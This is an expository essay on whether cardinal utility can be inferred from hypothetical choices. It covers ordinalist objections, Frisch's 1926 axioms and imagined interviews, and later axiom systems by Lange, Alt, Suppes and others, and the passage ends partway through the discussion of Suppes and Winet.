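# Inferring Cardinal Utility from Hypothetical Choices

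## What is cardinal utility, and why do ordinary choices not reveal it?

In economics and decision theory, a utility is a number that represents how much an agent wants an option. Utility is cardinal when the sizes of the gaps between these numbers are meaningful, not just their order. Temperature is the usual comparison. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and different-sized degrees, but on both scales the rise from 10 °C to 30 °C is twice the rise from 10 °C to 20 °C. Similarly, if a person's utility is cardinal, we can say that moving from A to B improves things for her twice as much as moving from B to C.

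The question matters most for money. Most people would say that an extra hundred pounds adds less utility for someone once she has plenty than it did when she had little, but it is surprisingly hard to say what in her choices would make this true.

### Preferences as answers to questions

Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, treat an agent's preferences as answers to a questionnaire. For every pair of options x and y, the agent marks one of three statements: I prefer x, I prefer y, or I regard them as equally desirable. The agent cannot answer "I like x much better than y", so the answers rank the options but don't show how strongly the agent prefers one to another.

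A person can have preferences over options that are not available to her. Osborne and Rubinstein give the example of preferences about what she would have done had she lived 3,000 years ago. A hypothetical choice question asks what an agent would choose, without giving her the thing chosen. Such questions are useful because markets provide few of the comparisons we want to observe. A shopper's receipts record what she bought at this year's prices and income, but not what she would buy with three times the income. The economist Robbins (1932) saw nothing wrong with asking. If two observers disagree about whether a man prefers n to m, they can ask him or, if they distrust his introspection, offer him the choice and observe what he picks.

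For the answers to form a ranking, economists require them to satisfy two consistency axioms, which link the answers to different questions. Completeness requires that for any x and y the agent finds x at least as good as y, or y at least as good as x, or both. She can therefore answer that they are equally good, but not that she cannot compare them. Transitivity requires that if she finds x at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, she also finds x at least as good as z.

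People sometimes violate transitivity. Osborne and Rubinstein report an online questionnaire with 36 questions, one for each pair among nine holiday packages that differed in city, hotel, food and price. By April 2018 about 1,300 people had responded, and only 15% of the responses contained no violation. The questionnaire was tiring, though, and the median respondent violated transitivity in only 6 of the 84 possible triples. A quarter of respondents violated it in a triple where two of the three options were the same weekend in Paris with its features listed in a different order. Osborne and Rubinstein also remark that people tend to be embarrassed when someone shows them an intransitivity, and to revise their answers. In the rest of this section, the agent always satisfies both axioms, because the difficulty with cardinal utility arises even then.

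### One ranking, many scales

A utility function represents a ranking if it gives x a number at least as high as y's exactly when the agent finds x at least as good as y. With finitely many options, completeness and transitivity guarantee that such a function exists, and the proof in Osborne and Rubinstein builds one. Take the options the agent likes least and give them the number 1. Remove them, take the least liked of what remains, give those the number 2, and carry on until nothing is left. (For infinitely many options, such as all amounts of money, economists usually add a continuity condition: small changes in two options do not reverse a strict preference between them.)

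The numbers this construction assigns only rank the options. Osborne and Rubinstein apply it to a cinema with 40 rows of 50 seats and a visitor who always prefers a row farther back and, within a row, prefers seats farther to the left. The best seat in the front row gets utility 50 and the worst seat in the second row gets 51. The step to a better row has absolute priority for this visitor, yet it adds one unit, the same as moving one seat to the left. The size of these gaps has no meaning, because each number is only the stage at which the procedure sorted that seat.

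Utility of this kind is ordinal, meaning that the numbers represent only the order of preference, so any increasing transformation of them works equally well. For example, if an agent always prefers more money to less, both u = √x and v = x² represent her ranking of positive amounts x, since both increase with x. But each additional hundred pounds adds less utility than the last under u and more under v.

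| Amount x | u = √x | Gain in u | v = x² | Gain in v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £100 | 10.00 | | 10,000 | |
| £200 | 14.14 | 4.14 | 40,000 | 30,000 |
| £300 | 17.32 | 3.18 | 90,000 | 50,000 |

Marginal utility is the extra utility from a small additional amount of a good or of money, or in calculus, the derivative of the utility function. Under u it equals 1/(2√x), which falls as x grows. Under v it equals 2x, which rises. An agent with utility u values her third hundred about three-quarters as much as her second, while an agent with utility v values it five-thirds as much. Yet both give the same answer to every question of the form "would you rather have this sum or that one?"

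A cardinal scale allows much less freedom, because u can be replaced only by a·u + b, with a greater than zero. This positive affine transformation changes the unit and the zero point, as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit does. It leaves ratios of differences unchanged, because b cancels out of every difference and a cancels out of every ratio of differences. Under 5u + 7, for example, the third hundred is still worth 0.77 times as much as the second. *How cardinal utility entered economic analysis* (Moscati, 2013) traces this definition to debates between 1909 and 1944, and notes that economists did not at first use the word "cardinal" for it.

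Data identify a utility scale if, together with the stated assumptions, they are consistent with only one scale, apart from the choice of unit and zero point. A ranking of sums of money does not identify a scale, because √x, x² and infinitely many other functions all fit it.

### What several goods add, and what they do not

Agents rank bundles of goods as well as amounts of a single good. From their rankings of different combinations of loaves and eggs, for example, we can learn how many eggs an agent would trade for a loaf. This is quantitative information about the agent's preferences, but it isn't enough to determine cardinal utility.

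Suppose that u(x, y) represents an agent's ranking of bundles of x loaves and y eggs, and let F be any increasing function with a positive slope F′. Then F(u) represents the same ranking. By the chain rule its marginal utilities are

F′(u) · uₓ for bread, and F′(u) · u_y for eggs,

where uₓ and u_y are the marginal utilities under u. At any one bundle both contain the same factor F′(u), so it cancels from their ratio. The ratio is therefore a fact about the agent's ranking, whichever function one uses to represent it. Hicks and Allen (1934), in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value. Part I*, renamed it the marginal rate of substitution: the quantity of one good that would just compensate for the loss of a marginal unit of another.

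Now compare the marginal utility of bread at two different bundles, A and B. Under F(u) the ratio is

[F′(u(A)) / F′(u(B))] · [uₓ(A) / uₓ(B)].

The first bracket equals 1 if the agent finds A and B equally good, because F then has the same slope at both. But diminishing marginal utility concerns whether bread matters less to her when she has more bread and the same number of eggs. She prefers the bundle with more bread, so F′ may differ by any amount between the two bundles. The bracket equals 1 for all pairs of bundles only if F′ is constant, meaning that F is affine.

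For x loaves of bread and y eggs, the utility functions u = √(xy) and v = (xy)² rank all bundles of positive amounts in the same order. With 2 loaves and 6 eggs, the marginal utilities of bread and eggs are 0.87 and 0.29 under u, and 144 and 48 under v. The ratio is 3 under both functions, so for small changes, eggs compensate for lost bread at a rate of about three eggs per loaf. If the agent gets a third loaf, the marginal utility of bread falls from 0.87 to 0.71 under u but rises from 144 to 216 under v. Hicks and Allen warned that anyone who kept the language of marginal utility would drift into comparing marginal utilities at different quantities, and they called such comparisons "indefensible".

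An agent's choices can reveal a diminishing rate of exchange between two goods, but this does not imply diminishing marginal utility. As she gives up eggs for bread while staying equally well off, each further loaf is usually worth fewer eggs to her. In the example, the rate of exchange is y/x, which falls as bread replaces eggs. The rate is the same under v, where the marginal utility of each good rises with its quantity. Hicks (1946), in *Value and Capital*, shows that the converse implication also fails. The rate of exchange can rise even though the marginal utility of each good diminishes, if having more bread lowers the marginal utility of eggs strongly enough and having fewer eggs raises that of bread.

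The same indeterminacy affects other ideas economists had built on utility. Francis Edgeworth and Vilfredo Pareto defined two goods as complementary when more of one raises the marginal utility of the other, and as competitive when it lowers it. Hicks and Allen (1934), in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value. Part II*, differentiate F(u) a second time and find that the sign of this effect depends on the choice of F. Bread and eggs are complementary under √(xy) and competitive under −1/(xy), though both functions give the same ranking.

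So riskless rankings of whole bundles cannot by themselves show diminishing marginal utility, however many we collect. Even if an agent consistently ranked every possible bundle, including those no market has ever offered, √(xy) and (xy)² would fit her answers equally well. Hypothetical questions let us learn about a wider range of situations, but to show diminishing marginal utility they must ask for something other than such rankings.

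### The ordinalist objection

In the 1930s many economists concluded that they should stop treating utility as a quantity. Earlier writers such as Alfred Marshall and Léon Walras had thought one could measure utility given enough facts. Hicks and Allen credited Pareto with the decisive step of showing that facts about people's behaviour establish only a scale of preferences. One can number successive positions on that scale 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, and either series will do "so far as the actual behaviour of any individual can possibly show".

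In *Value and Capital*, Hicks made this a rule of method. Each of an agent's indifference curves joins all the bundles she finds equally good, and a budget line shows the bundles she can afford. She buys the bundle at which the line just touches the highest curve it reaches. Her choice is the same however much better one curve is than another. Hicks argued that since the theory of demand works without quantitative utility, economists should follow Occam's razor and do without it. He discarded marginal utility and its diminution first.

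The objection combines a proof with a recommendation, and they are not equally strong. The proof is sound, but it covers only rankings of bundles received for certain. People also choose between risky prospects, so the remark about the "actual behaviour of any individual" goes well beyond the proof. The recommendation depends on the theory's purpose. If the aim is to explain what people buy, a quantity that the explanation does not need should be left out. Hicks himself conceded that the argument from indifference curves does not count against a suitable measure of satisfaction if someone has other grounds for believing in one.

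### Rich and poor

In *The Economics of Welfare*, Pigou argued that moving income from a relatively rich man to a relatively poor man "of similar temperament" must increase the sum of satisfaction, because it meets more intense wants at the expense of less intense ones. This depends on whether marginal utility falls as income rises. Suppose one man has £900, another has £100, and £200 is moved from the first to the second. If each man's utility is the square root of his income, the total rises from 40 to about 43.8. If it is the square of his income, the total falls from 820,000 to 580,000. Both functions rank incomes in the same order, so an ordinal scale cannot distinguish them.

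A cardinal scale for each man would still not be enough. Suppose we had established that √x measures each man's utility, up to the choice of unit and zero. Then 10√x is an equally good scale for the rich man, and with that unit the same transfer lowers the total from 310 to about 282. Pigou ruled this out by assuming that the two men have similar temperaments, and he admitted that his conclusion would be seriously doubtful if the rich were inherently able to get more satisfaction from a given income. Robbins challenged this assumption by imagining a representative of another civilisation who assures us that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower caste. We might find the view hateful, he argued, but no observation would refute it, and asking members of the two castes would not help, since no one can inspect another person's mind. Robbins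 thought that treating people as having equal capacities for satisfaction was a convention, which could be defended on ethical or practical grounds but not as a scientific finding. None of the methods for inferring utility from one agent's choices supplies this comparison between persons, but they may supply the shape of each person's scale, which Pigou's argument also needs.

### Four kinds of further evidence

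If rankings of bundles are too thin, something must be added to them.

One way to infer cardinal utility is to ask the agent to compare changes instead of end points, such as whether going from £100 to £200 would be a greater improvement than going from £200 to £300. Ragnar Frisch's axioms of 1926 start from choices of roughly this kind. A second way is to look at trade-offs between goods, or between dates, assuming that total utility is a sum of separate parts, so that a fixed amount of one good can be used to measure the utility of successive amounts of another. A third is to offer gambles. An agent who chooses between a sure £200 and an even chance of £100 or £300 must weigh a possible gain against a possible loss, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem gives conditions under which such choices fix a cardinal scale. A fourth is to ask the same question many times and count the answers,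 assuming that the agent picks the better option more reliably when the gap in utility is larger.

Each method rules out the unwanted transformations by adding an assumption that a ranking alone does not require. The assumption may be that the agent compares changes consistently, that her utility is additive, that she weighs outcomes by their probabilities, or that her errors follow a known pattern. An agent can have complete and transitive preferences and still violate any of these assumptions.

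## How did Ragnar Frisch define marginal utility through imagined choices?

In *Sur un problème d'économie pure* (1926), the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch proposed to make marginal utility measurable by asking an agent to compare changes. He presented this as an attempt to realise the dream of William Stanley Jevons, who had hoped to infer how marginal utility varies by observing how people cut their purchases when prices rise. Economists had long treated utility as a quantity, but Frisch thought none had stated the axioms that would justify this. His own were apparently the first axioms for consumer behaviour, according to Bjerkholt and Dupont in *Ragnar Frisch's Axiomatic Approach in Econometrics*.

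### Fisher's loaves and Pareto's steps

Frisch had two main forerunners. The first was the American economist Irving Fisher, whose 1892 dissertation, *Mathematical Investigations in the Theory of Value and Prices*, defined utility through what a person would choose. Amounts of two different goods have equal utility if the person has no desire for one to the exclusion of the other. Fisher then used one good to measure another. If someone eats 100 loaves a year, she might value the last loaf as much as a certain small amount of oil. If she ate 150 loaves and used the same total amount of oil, she might value the last loaf at only half that small amount. Fisher would then define the utility of the 150th loaf as half that of the 100th. He proposed using the utility of some such marginal loaf as the unit, which he called a "util".

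Oil is a reliable measure only if its marginal utility stays the same when she eats more bread. Fisher stated this assumption and added that if it were false, two applications of his definition would give conflicting results.

Frisch called this kind of procedure a vicious circle, because we cannot say whether two goods are independent until we have a way to measure marginal utility. In the previous section's example, agents with utility √(xy) and (xy)² both trade bread for eggs at the rate y/x. With six eggs, a marginal loaf is worth three eggs to someone who has two loaves, and one and a half eggs to someone who has four. By Fisher's rule the marginal utility of bread has halved, but it has fallen by only 29% under √(xy) and has doubled under (xy)². Comparing several measuring goods would not expose the error. If we add a third good z and use √(xyz), measuring with eggs and measuring with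 z both give the same wrong result, that the marginal utility of bread has halved.

The second forerunner was Vilfredo Pareto. *The Contributions of Ragnar Frisch to Economics and Econometrics* (Chipman, 1998) quotes a passage in which Pareto suggested that a man may know roughly whether he gains more pleasure in moving from combination I to II than from II to III. If he could judge this precisely, we could look for combinations where the two gains are equal, and moving from I to III would then give exactly twice the pleasure of moving from I to II. Pareto did not pursue the idea because he thought such judgements too imprecise for science. Bjerkholt and Dupont think Frisch most likely took the idea from him, while Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, think Frisch was probably unaware of the passage. In either case, Frisch replaced Pareto's comparison of pleasures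 with a choice.

### The axioms

Frisch described an agent's position by a list x of how much she has of each good. (In the bread example, x was just a number of loaves.) A change p is a list of gains and losses, and (x, p) means receiving p at position x. The sign > means that the agent prefers the option on the left to the one on the right.

Frisch gave three axioms for changes that start from the same position and three parallel ones for changes that start from different positions. He later called the first group local and the second interlocal.

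| Axiom | Local | Interlocal |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | For any p and q, the agent prefers (x, p), prefers (x, q) or is indifferent | For any p and q, the agent prefers (x, p), prefers (y, q) or is indifferent |
| Coordination | If (x, p) > (x, q) and (x, q) > (x, r), then (x, p) > (x, r) | If (x, p) > (y, q) and (y, q) > (z, r), then (x, p) > (z, r) |
| Addition (infinitesimal changes only) | If (x, p) > (x, q) and (x, r) > (x, s), then (x, p + r) > (x, q + s) | If (x, p) > (y, q) and (x, r) > (y, s), then (x, p + r) > (y, q + s) |

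The coordination and addition axioms also hold if indifference replaces preference. The choice and coordination axioms are completeness and transitivity applied to changes. For the interlocal choice axiom, Frisch imagined an agent who knows she will be in position x on one occasion and position y on another, and who can have either p on the first occasion or q on the second.

Frisch's addition axiom covers only very small changes. It would be unreasonable for large ones. Suppose a family with no meat in the house prefers a ham to three cinema tickets and also to a bottle of wine. It may still prefer the tickets and the wine together to two hams, because the second ham is worth less to it than the first. A thin slice of ham also changes the value of the next slice, but as the slices get thinner, this change becomes negligible compared with the value of the slice itself. If the axiom covered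 changes of every size, each ham in a gift of ten would have to count as much as the first. Provided the family treats ten hams at once the same way as ten hams one after another, this would rule out the falling marginal utility that Frisch wanted to measure.

Nobody can offer an infinitesimal amount of ham, so any real question uses a finite change, and the answer gives only the average marginal utility over that change.

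### From the answers to a scale

The local axioms come first in the derivation. At position x, look for small changes that the agent finds exactly as good as no change at all, such as giving up a pound of ham for three tickets. By the addition axiom, sums and multiples of such neutral changes are also neutral. With two goods they therefore form a straight line through x, and with M goods a flat surface of M − 1 dimensions. Now draw an arrow u(x) at right angles to this surface, pointing to the side that the agent prefers. She ranks small changes δx by the inner product

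u(x) · δx = u₁δx₁ + u₂δx₂ + … + u_M δx_M.

The components u₁, u₂ and so on are the marginal utilities of the goods, but so far only their ratios mean anything. Doubling the length of the arrow doubles every product and leaves the ranking unchanged. Frisch noted that the direction of the arrow is enough for most of the theory of exchange. The length can still vary in any way from one position to the next, just as the factor F′(u) could when we had only a ranking of bundles.

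The interlocal axioms fix the lengths. A small change at x matches the change at y that the agent considers equally good. The choice and coordination axioms ensure that a better change at x matches a better change at y, but they do not ensure that doubling the change at x doubles the matching change at y. The addition axiom does: if p at x is as good as q at y, then 2p at x is as good as 2q at y, and likewise for other multiples. One number is therefore enough to relate changes at the two positions. Frisch called it c and defined it as the distance the agent must move along the arrow at one position to match a unit of distance along the arrow at the other.

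By coordination, these numbers multiply along a chain of positions. It is therefore enough to compare every position x with a single reference position a, which gives a number cₓ for each x. Frisch then set

length of u(x) = length of u(a) / cₓ.

If the agent has to move twice as far at x to match a given gain at a, each step at x is worth half as much as a step at a. With the lengths fixed this way, she prefers δx at x to δy at y exactly when u(x) · δx is greater than u(y) · δy.

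For example, let x be a family's tight budget and y a more generous one, and treat a pound of ham as a small change. At x, the family would trade a pound of ham for three tickets. If the unit is the utility of a ticket at x, the marginal utilities of ham and tickets are (3, 1). At y, the family would trade a pound of ham for two tickets, so the marginal utilities are in the ratio 2 to 1. They could be (1.5, 0.75) or (6, 3), and the second pair would mean that both goods have higher marginal utility when the family is richer. If the family finds two pounds of ham at y as good as one pound at x, the marginal utility of ham at y must be 1.5, half of what it was at x, and that of tickets must be 0.75.

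Frisch's formula gives the same result. One pound of ham at x covers 0.95 along the arrow there, and two pounds at y cover 1.79, so c is 1.89. Dividing the length of (3, 1), which is 3.16, by 1.89 gives 1.68, the length of (1.5, 0.75). The scale also predicts answers to new questions. Five tickets at y are worth 3.75 and a pound of ham at x is worth 3, so the family should prefer the tickets.

The length of u(a) can still be chosen freely, so each person has her own unit. Like Robbins a few years later, Frisch doubted that anyone could compare these units objectively. He likened the problem to asking whether two people who both call a thing red have the same experience of it.

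The proof has gaps. Chipman calls it a sketch, and Baccelli and Mongin describe it as a formalisation "without a proper axiomatization". One gap is that the six axioms do not guarantee that a matching change exists. A family might value any improvement at x, however slight, above every improvement at y. It can satisfy all six axioms, but no amount of ham at y will match a slice at x, so c does not exist. Frisch needed a further condition to exclude such cases. He did exclude the corresponding case at a single position, by setting aside positions with too few neutral changes to form a surface.

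### Ham or cinema tickets

Frisch proposed to obtain the answers through "experiments by interrogation". He gave his fullest example in lectures at Yale in 1930, and Herfeld (2019) quotes it at length in *Imagination Rather Than Observation in Econometrics*. In it, a working man's family has planned its spending for the year in detail, and everything will go according to plan. Someone offers the family a present of either a pound of ham every month or 36 cinema tickets. The family must consume whichever it chooses, and may not sell the present or change the rest of its budget.

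Frisch called the planned budget the "delivery situation" and the two presents "choice-objects". In the notation of the axioms, the delivery situation is the position x and the presents are the changes p and q. He also described an exchange in which the budget already includes the ham, a cinema opens in town, and the family must decide whether to give up 12 pounds of ham for 36 tickets, with no other adjustment allowed. A family indifferent to the exchange would be trading at three tickets to the pound, as in the example above.

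Frisch said that answers given under the ban on selling define direct utility, and that answers given without it define indirect utility, which depends on market prices. To illustrate the difference, he imagined offering a passionate smoker either 50 good Havana cigars or a carload of California peaches. The smoker will take the peaches if he may sell them, since the money will buy cigars and much else, but he will probably take the cigars if he has to keep and consume what he chooses.

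Money used only as a medium of exchange has no direct utility in this sense, so a question about the value of an extra hundred pounds has no definite meaning until the delivery situation includes a list of prices. If prices differ between the poorer and the richer position, the answers could differ because of the prices as well as the wealth.

Frisch did not think anyone needed to conduct these interviews. They might be prohibitively expensive, but to define utility, the experiments only had to be "possible in principle". He compared them with the light signals that physicists imagine when they define time in the theory of relativity. Nobody has to send the signals, because their purpose is to give the concept a precise meaning. His respondent was also imaginary, a typical individual whose answers the axioms described.

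### From marginal to total utility

The 1926 axioms yield marginal utilities at every position, but not total utility. Frisch remarked at the time that getting from marginal to total utility was harder than it looked, and he returned to the problem in lectures in Paris in 1933. The lectures appeared in English only in 2009, as *The Problems and Methods of Econometrics*. By then, Bjerkholt and Dupont had already reconstructed the axioms from his manuscripts.

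If we calculate total utility by adding up the gains along a path from one position to another, the sum may depend on the path. Suppose an extra pound of ham always adds 3 units, while an extra ticket adds 1 unit if the family has no extra ham and 2 units if it has an extra pound. Taking the ham first adds 3 + 2 = 5 units, while taking the ticket first adds 1 + 3 = 4. The family ends up with the same goods either way, so no single number can be the utility of having them.

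Economists call this the problem of integrability. Write ωᵢ for the marginal utility of good i, and ωᵢⱼ for the rate at which it changes with the quantity of good j. For smooth marginal utilities, the sum is the same along every path if

ωᵢⱼ = ωⱼᵢ for every pair of goods.

Frisch called this the potential axiom. In the example it fails, because ham raises the marginal utility of tickets but tickets do not raise that of ham. The local answers alone would not reveal the failure. With two goods, the short lines of neutral changes at neighbouring positions normally join up into curves, and we could find a consistent total by changing the lengths of the arrows. But the interlocal answers have already fixed those lengths. An agent can therefore satisfy all six axioms of 1926 and still have no total utility function. With three or more goods, the neutral surfaces join up only if

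ωᵢ(ωⱼₖ − ωₖⱼ) + ωⱼ(ωₖᵢ − ωᵢₖ) + ωₖ(ωᵢⱼ − ωⱼᵢ) = 0,

which Frisch called the contact axiom. The potential axiom implies it, but not the other way round.

Frisch thought that most writers on the subject wrongly assumed that if the sum was the same along every path, it must be the agent's total utility. The marginal utilities describe only her choices between small changes, and she might choose between large packages by a different rule. Frisch imagined someone who values a whole package at the marginal utilities of her starting position. Suppose ham is the only good, so the potential axiom cannot fail, and the first ham in a year adds 3 units of utility while each later one adds 1. The sum along the path is 5 for three hams if she starts with none, and 6 for six hams if she already has one. If she uses only the starting values, she counts them as 9 and 6, so she chooses the three hams even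 though their sum is smaller.

To exclude such people, Frisch introduced a connectivity axiom. Suppose the agent prefers a small change a at x to a small change b at y, and also prefers a further small change p after a to a further small change q after b. Then she must prefer a followed by p, starting from x, to b followed by q, starting from y. For paths that include losses, he added an axiom that going somewhere and returning by the same route is as good as staying put. With these axioms, the sum along a path describes her choices between packages. If the potential axiom also holds, total utility depends only on position and is cardinal, meaning that it is fixed except for the choice of unit and zero point.

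### Choosing between two occasions

The scale depends on the interlocal answers, and it isn't obvious that these are choices. Roy Allen, who had worked with Hicks on the ordinal theory of demand, argued in 1935 that a comparison between increments of preference could not be "expressed in terms of the individual's acts of choice" and needed introspection, or questions to other people about their experiences. Baccelli and Mongin quote the passage, in which Allen was criticizing Oskar Lange's later revival of Pareto's idea.

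The objection is weaker against Frisch because his two occasions make the comparison a real choice. If a family expects a lean year followed by a prosperous one, someone could offer it either a pound of ham in the lean year or two pounds in the prosperous one, and then deliver whichever it chose.

But described this way, the choice is between two-year plans, one that adds ham to x and leaves y alone and another that adds ham to y and leaves x alone. A ranking of such plans is an ordinary ranking of bundles in which ham this year and ham next year are different goods, and it gives a rate of exchange between them. To conclude from this rate that the marginal utility of ham has halved, we must assume that the value of a plan is the sum of the utilities of the two years, with the same utility function for both. This assumption fails if the years interact. If a year of films gives the family a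 taste for the cinema, or if the family enjoys plenty more after hardship, then its answer about the second year depends on the first year as well as on y. Baccelli (2023) notes that utility differences usually come from choices under risk, choices over time or some other additively separable structure, and that theorists otherwise assume them. Frisch's method uses choices over time, and it requires the two years to be independent even though he had criticised the assumption that goods are independent of one another.

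His axioms at least allow a test of this. If one pound at x matches two at y, and one pound at y matches one and a half at z, then one pound at x should match three at z. If the family says four, the ratio between x and z depends on whether they are compared directly or through y, and there is no single scale. If every such chain holds, the family ranks two-year plans as if it were adding up yearly utilities. The square of that sum would represent the same ranking, so the answers measure marginal utility only if one accepts that the utilities of separate years should be added.

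Impatience causes a simpler distortion. Suppose the family gives next year's satisfaction only 80% of the weight of this year's, and finds one pound of ham this year at x as good as two pounds next year at y. The marginal utility of ham at y is then 62.5% of what it is at x, but an interviewer who ignored impatience would infer 50%. The interviewer could correct for this by also asking about the opposite order, with the prosperous year first. The family would then find 1.28 pounds at y as good as one pound at x. The geometric mean of 2 and 1.28 is 1.6, which is the correct ratio of marginal utility at x to marginal utility at y.

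### Who supplies the answers?

Frisch wanted to keep introspection out of economics. In the Yale lectures he compared defining marginal utility by felt satisfaction to defining force as the strain of lifting heavy things. People understand such a definition because they have had the experience, but it does not establish a quantity.

Herfeld argues that Frisch's imagined interviews bring introspection back. The respondent is a fictitious rational agent whose answers follow from the axioms. The interviews are supposed to make the axioms plausible, but Frisch admitted that without axioms the interviews would be "a complete chaos without any meaning". An economist deciding which axioms to adopt therefore has to rely on experience, common sense, and her sense of how she would choose herself. Herfeld concludes that the interviews were thought experiments, not real experiments that had yet to be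 carried out.

Frisch defended his axioms by arguing that an economist may adopt any axioms she likes, as long as the resulting theory agrees with observation. In relativity, too, the imaginary signals eventually lead to relations that physicists can verify. He thought bizarre situations in which an axiom fails were irrelevant, since economics deals with typical behaviour.

This answer is reasonable for the local axioms. In Frisch's theory, a consumer buys goods until their marginal utilities are proportional to their prices, so her purchases show the direction of u(x) at the point where she stops, but not its length, which is what makes the scale cardinal. When Frisch turned to statistics in the same 1926 paper, he set aside his general method and assumed that goods were independent. Chipman shows that Frisch's formula for the marginal utility of money conflicted with his other assumptions.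 Agreement with market data therefore could not confirm the interlocal axioms on their own.

A real respondent may give answers that the axioms forbid. Frisch thought that an actual interview could sometimes come very close to an imaginary one, and after the war he questioned politicians to estimate their preferences over economic policies. But even a real respondent would have to use her imagination. In the Paris lectures, Frisch called a question immediate if it concerns the respondent's situation when she answers, and mediate if she has to picture another one. No interlocal question can be wholly immediate, since she cannot be in two positions at once. If a poor family underestimates how much it would still enjoy ham after becoming rich, its answers will make marginal utility appear to fall faster than it does.

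## Which other choices without risk can fix a utility scale?

Frisch started from very small changes and needed extra axioms to reach total utility. In *The Determinateness of the Utility Function* (1934), the Polish economist Oskar Lange tried a more direct approach. He assumed that a person can rank moves of any size from one bundle to another, as Pareto had briefly suggested. He claimed that anyone who can do this has a cardinal utility, but his proof was unsound. In 1936 the mathematician Franz Alt gave sufficient conditions, in what Baccelli and Mongin describe as one of the first representation theorems. Such a theorem lists the conditions under which numbers of a given kind can represent a person's answers.

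### A ruler made of equal improvements

Write x → w for the change from x to w. The agent's answers rank all such changes, and we want a utility function u for which

x → w is at least as good as z → y exactly when u(w) − u(x) ≥ u(y) − u(z).

Krantz, Luce and colleagues give a standard set of conditions in *Foundations of Measurement* (1971). The ranking of changes must be complete and transitive, and it must satisfy four further conditions:

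- Reversal: if x → w is at least as good as z → y, then y → z is at least as good as w → x. In other words, the greater gain becomes the greater loss when the agent has to go back.
- Concatenation: if a → b is at least as good as p → q, and b → c is at least as good as q → r, then a → c is at least as good as p → r.
- Solvability: if x → w is a greater improvement than z → y, and z → y is itself an improvement, then there is an option v between x and w for which x → v is exactly as good as z → y. There is also an option v′ for which v′ → w is exactly as good.
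- The Archimedean condition: a series of equal improvements cannot go on for ever without passing a given option.

Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet had published an earlier system in 1955, but it treated x → w and w → x as equally large, like the distance between two towns in either direction. For preferences, this would mean that the agent does not care whether she moves up or down, which Baccelli and Mongin call absurd. Reversal, a much weaker condition, replaced this assumption.

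To see how the conditions produce a scale, suppose an interviewer asks a woman to compare sums of money. He picks £100 and £400 as the first two points on the scale, and asks what sum she would have to reach from £400 for the rise to be exactly as good as the rise from £100 to £400. She answers £900. He repeats the question starting from £900, and she answers £1,600. £100, £400, £900 and £1,600 form a standard sequence, in which each step adds the same utility. The steps are £300, £500 and £700, so her marginal utility of money is falling.

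Concatenation allows the interviewer to count steps. It implies that two steps up from £100 are exactly as good as two steps up from £400, and likewise for any number of steps from any starting mark. He can then measure a large change by the number of steps that fit into it. Solvability ensures that the marks he needs exist, and the Archimedean condition ensures that the count is finite. To measure a change that falls between marks, he can use smaller steps if the options allow them. For example, if she finds £100 → £225 exactly as good as £225 → £400, then £225 marks half a step.

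Any function u that represents her answers must assign the same difference to every step. Once the interviewer has set u(£100) = 0 and u(£400) = 1, u(£900) must be 2 and u(£1,600) must be 3. The scale is therefore unique up to the choice of unit and zero.

Baccelli and Mongin point out that this uniqueness holds only if we have already decided to represent changes by subtraction. We could instead represent them by division, so that x → w is at least as good as z → y exactly when v(w)/v(x) ≥ v(y)/v(z). The function v = 2ᵘ then fits the woman's answers as well as u does.

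| Sum | u (equal steps add 1) | Rise in u per extra £100 | v (equal steps double it) | Rise in v per extra £100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £100 | 0 | | 1 | |
| £400 | 1 | 0.33 | 2 | 0.33 |
| £900 | 2 | 0.20 | 4 | 0.40 |
| £1,600 | 3 | 0.14 | 8 | 0.57 |

Someone who computed marginal utility from v would conclude that it rises. Baccelli and Mongin therefore call u "relatively cardinal", but they do not think the result undermines the method, and they seem right. Her answers establish that going from £100 to £400 is as good an improvement as going from £900 to £1,600, so a scale whose differences are supposed to measure improvements must give the two equal differences. But we choose u over v because we want differences to measure improvements, and no further answer from her could supply that reason.

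### Samuelson's objection

Lange had assumed that there is a utility function whose differences match the ranking of changes. If one exists and the options vary continuously, it is unique up to the choice of unit and zero. Paul Samuelson showed in *The Numerical Representation of Ordered Classifications and the Concept of Utility* (1938) that the ranking alone does not guarantee that such a function exists. The ranking must also satisfy a condition like concatenation, which Samuelson regarded as an arbitrary restriction on how a person may rank changes.

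The woman in the example could easily violate this condition. She might say that each step in her sequence is exactly as good as the one before, but that £400 → £1,600 is better than £100 → £900, because a gain of £1,200 would let her replace her car and a gain of £800 would not. Her ranking of changes can still be complete and transitive and satisfy reversal. Yet no utility function has differences that match it, because each of these two changes spans two equal steps, so their utility differences would have to be equal.

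Samuelson was right that cardinality requires one more axiom, but whether that axiom is arbitrary is harder to settle. The idea of comparing two options doesn't require transitivity either, yet economists assume it. An interviewer can test both conditions with ordinary questions. People may respond differently, though, when they learn which one they have violated. Someone who discovers that she ranks three holidays in a circle tends to revise her answers, while the woman with the car has a reason for hers and may see nothing to correct.

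### Are these comparisons choices?

Answering "Which of these two changes is the greater improvement?" requires a judgement, and Roy Allen objected to this in Lange's work. Some theorists would not have shared his objection. Fishburn, in an expository survey of utility theory, noted that some behavioural scientists accept only people's choices, not their statements, as evidence of preference, and he declined to follow them. Suppes and Winet wrote that in many areas of economics "there seems little reason to be ashamed of direct appeals to introspection". But Suppes thought choices were better evidence, and he proposed three ways to derive comparisons of changes from them.

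We can ask someone who owns both x and z how much she would pay to replace x with w, and how much to replace z with y. If she would pay £30 for the first replacement and £20 for the second, the first is the better change. We could infer that it is one and a half times as good only if the marginal utility of money were constant, which is the sort of thing we are trying to find out. We could also ask how much work she would do for each replacement. Baccelli and Mongin object that both methods bring in a quantity from outside the original set of options. Her ranking of sums of money must then be independent of which options she owns, and some payment must exist that exactly offsets any difference between two options.

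The third proposal avoids payments. Suppes and Winet imagined a housewife who owns a toaster and a floor waxer, and who may trade either the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. If she trades the toaster, she prefers that exchange to the other. This is a real choice, and an experimenter could give her the appliance she picked.

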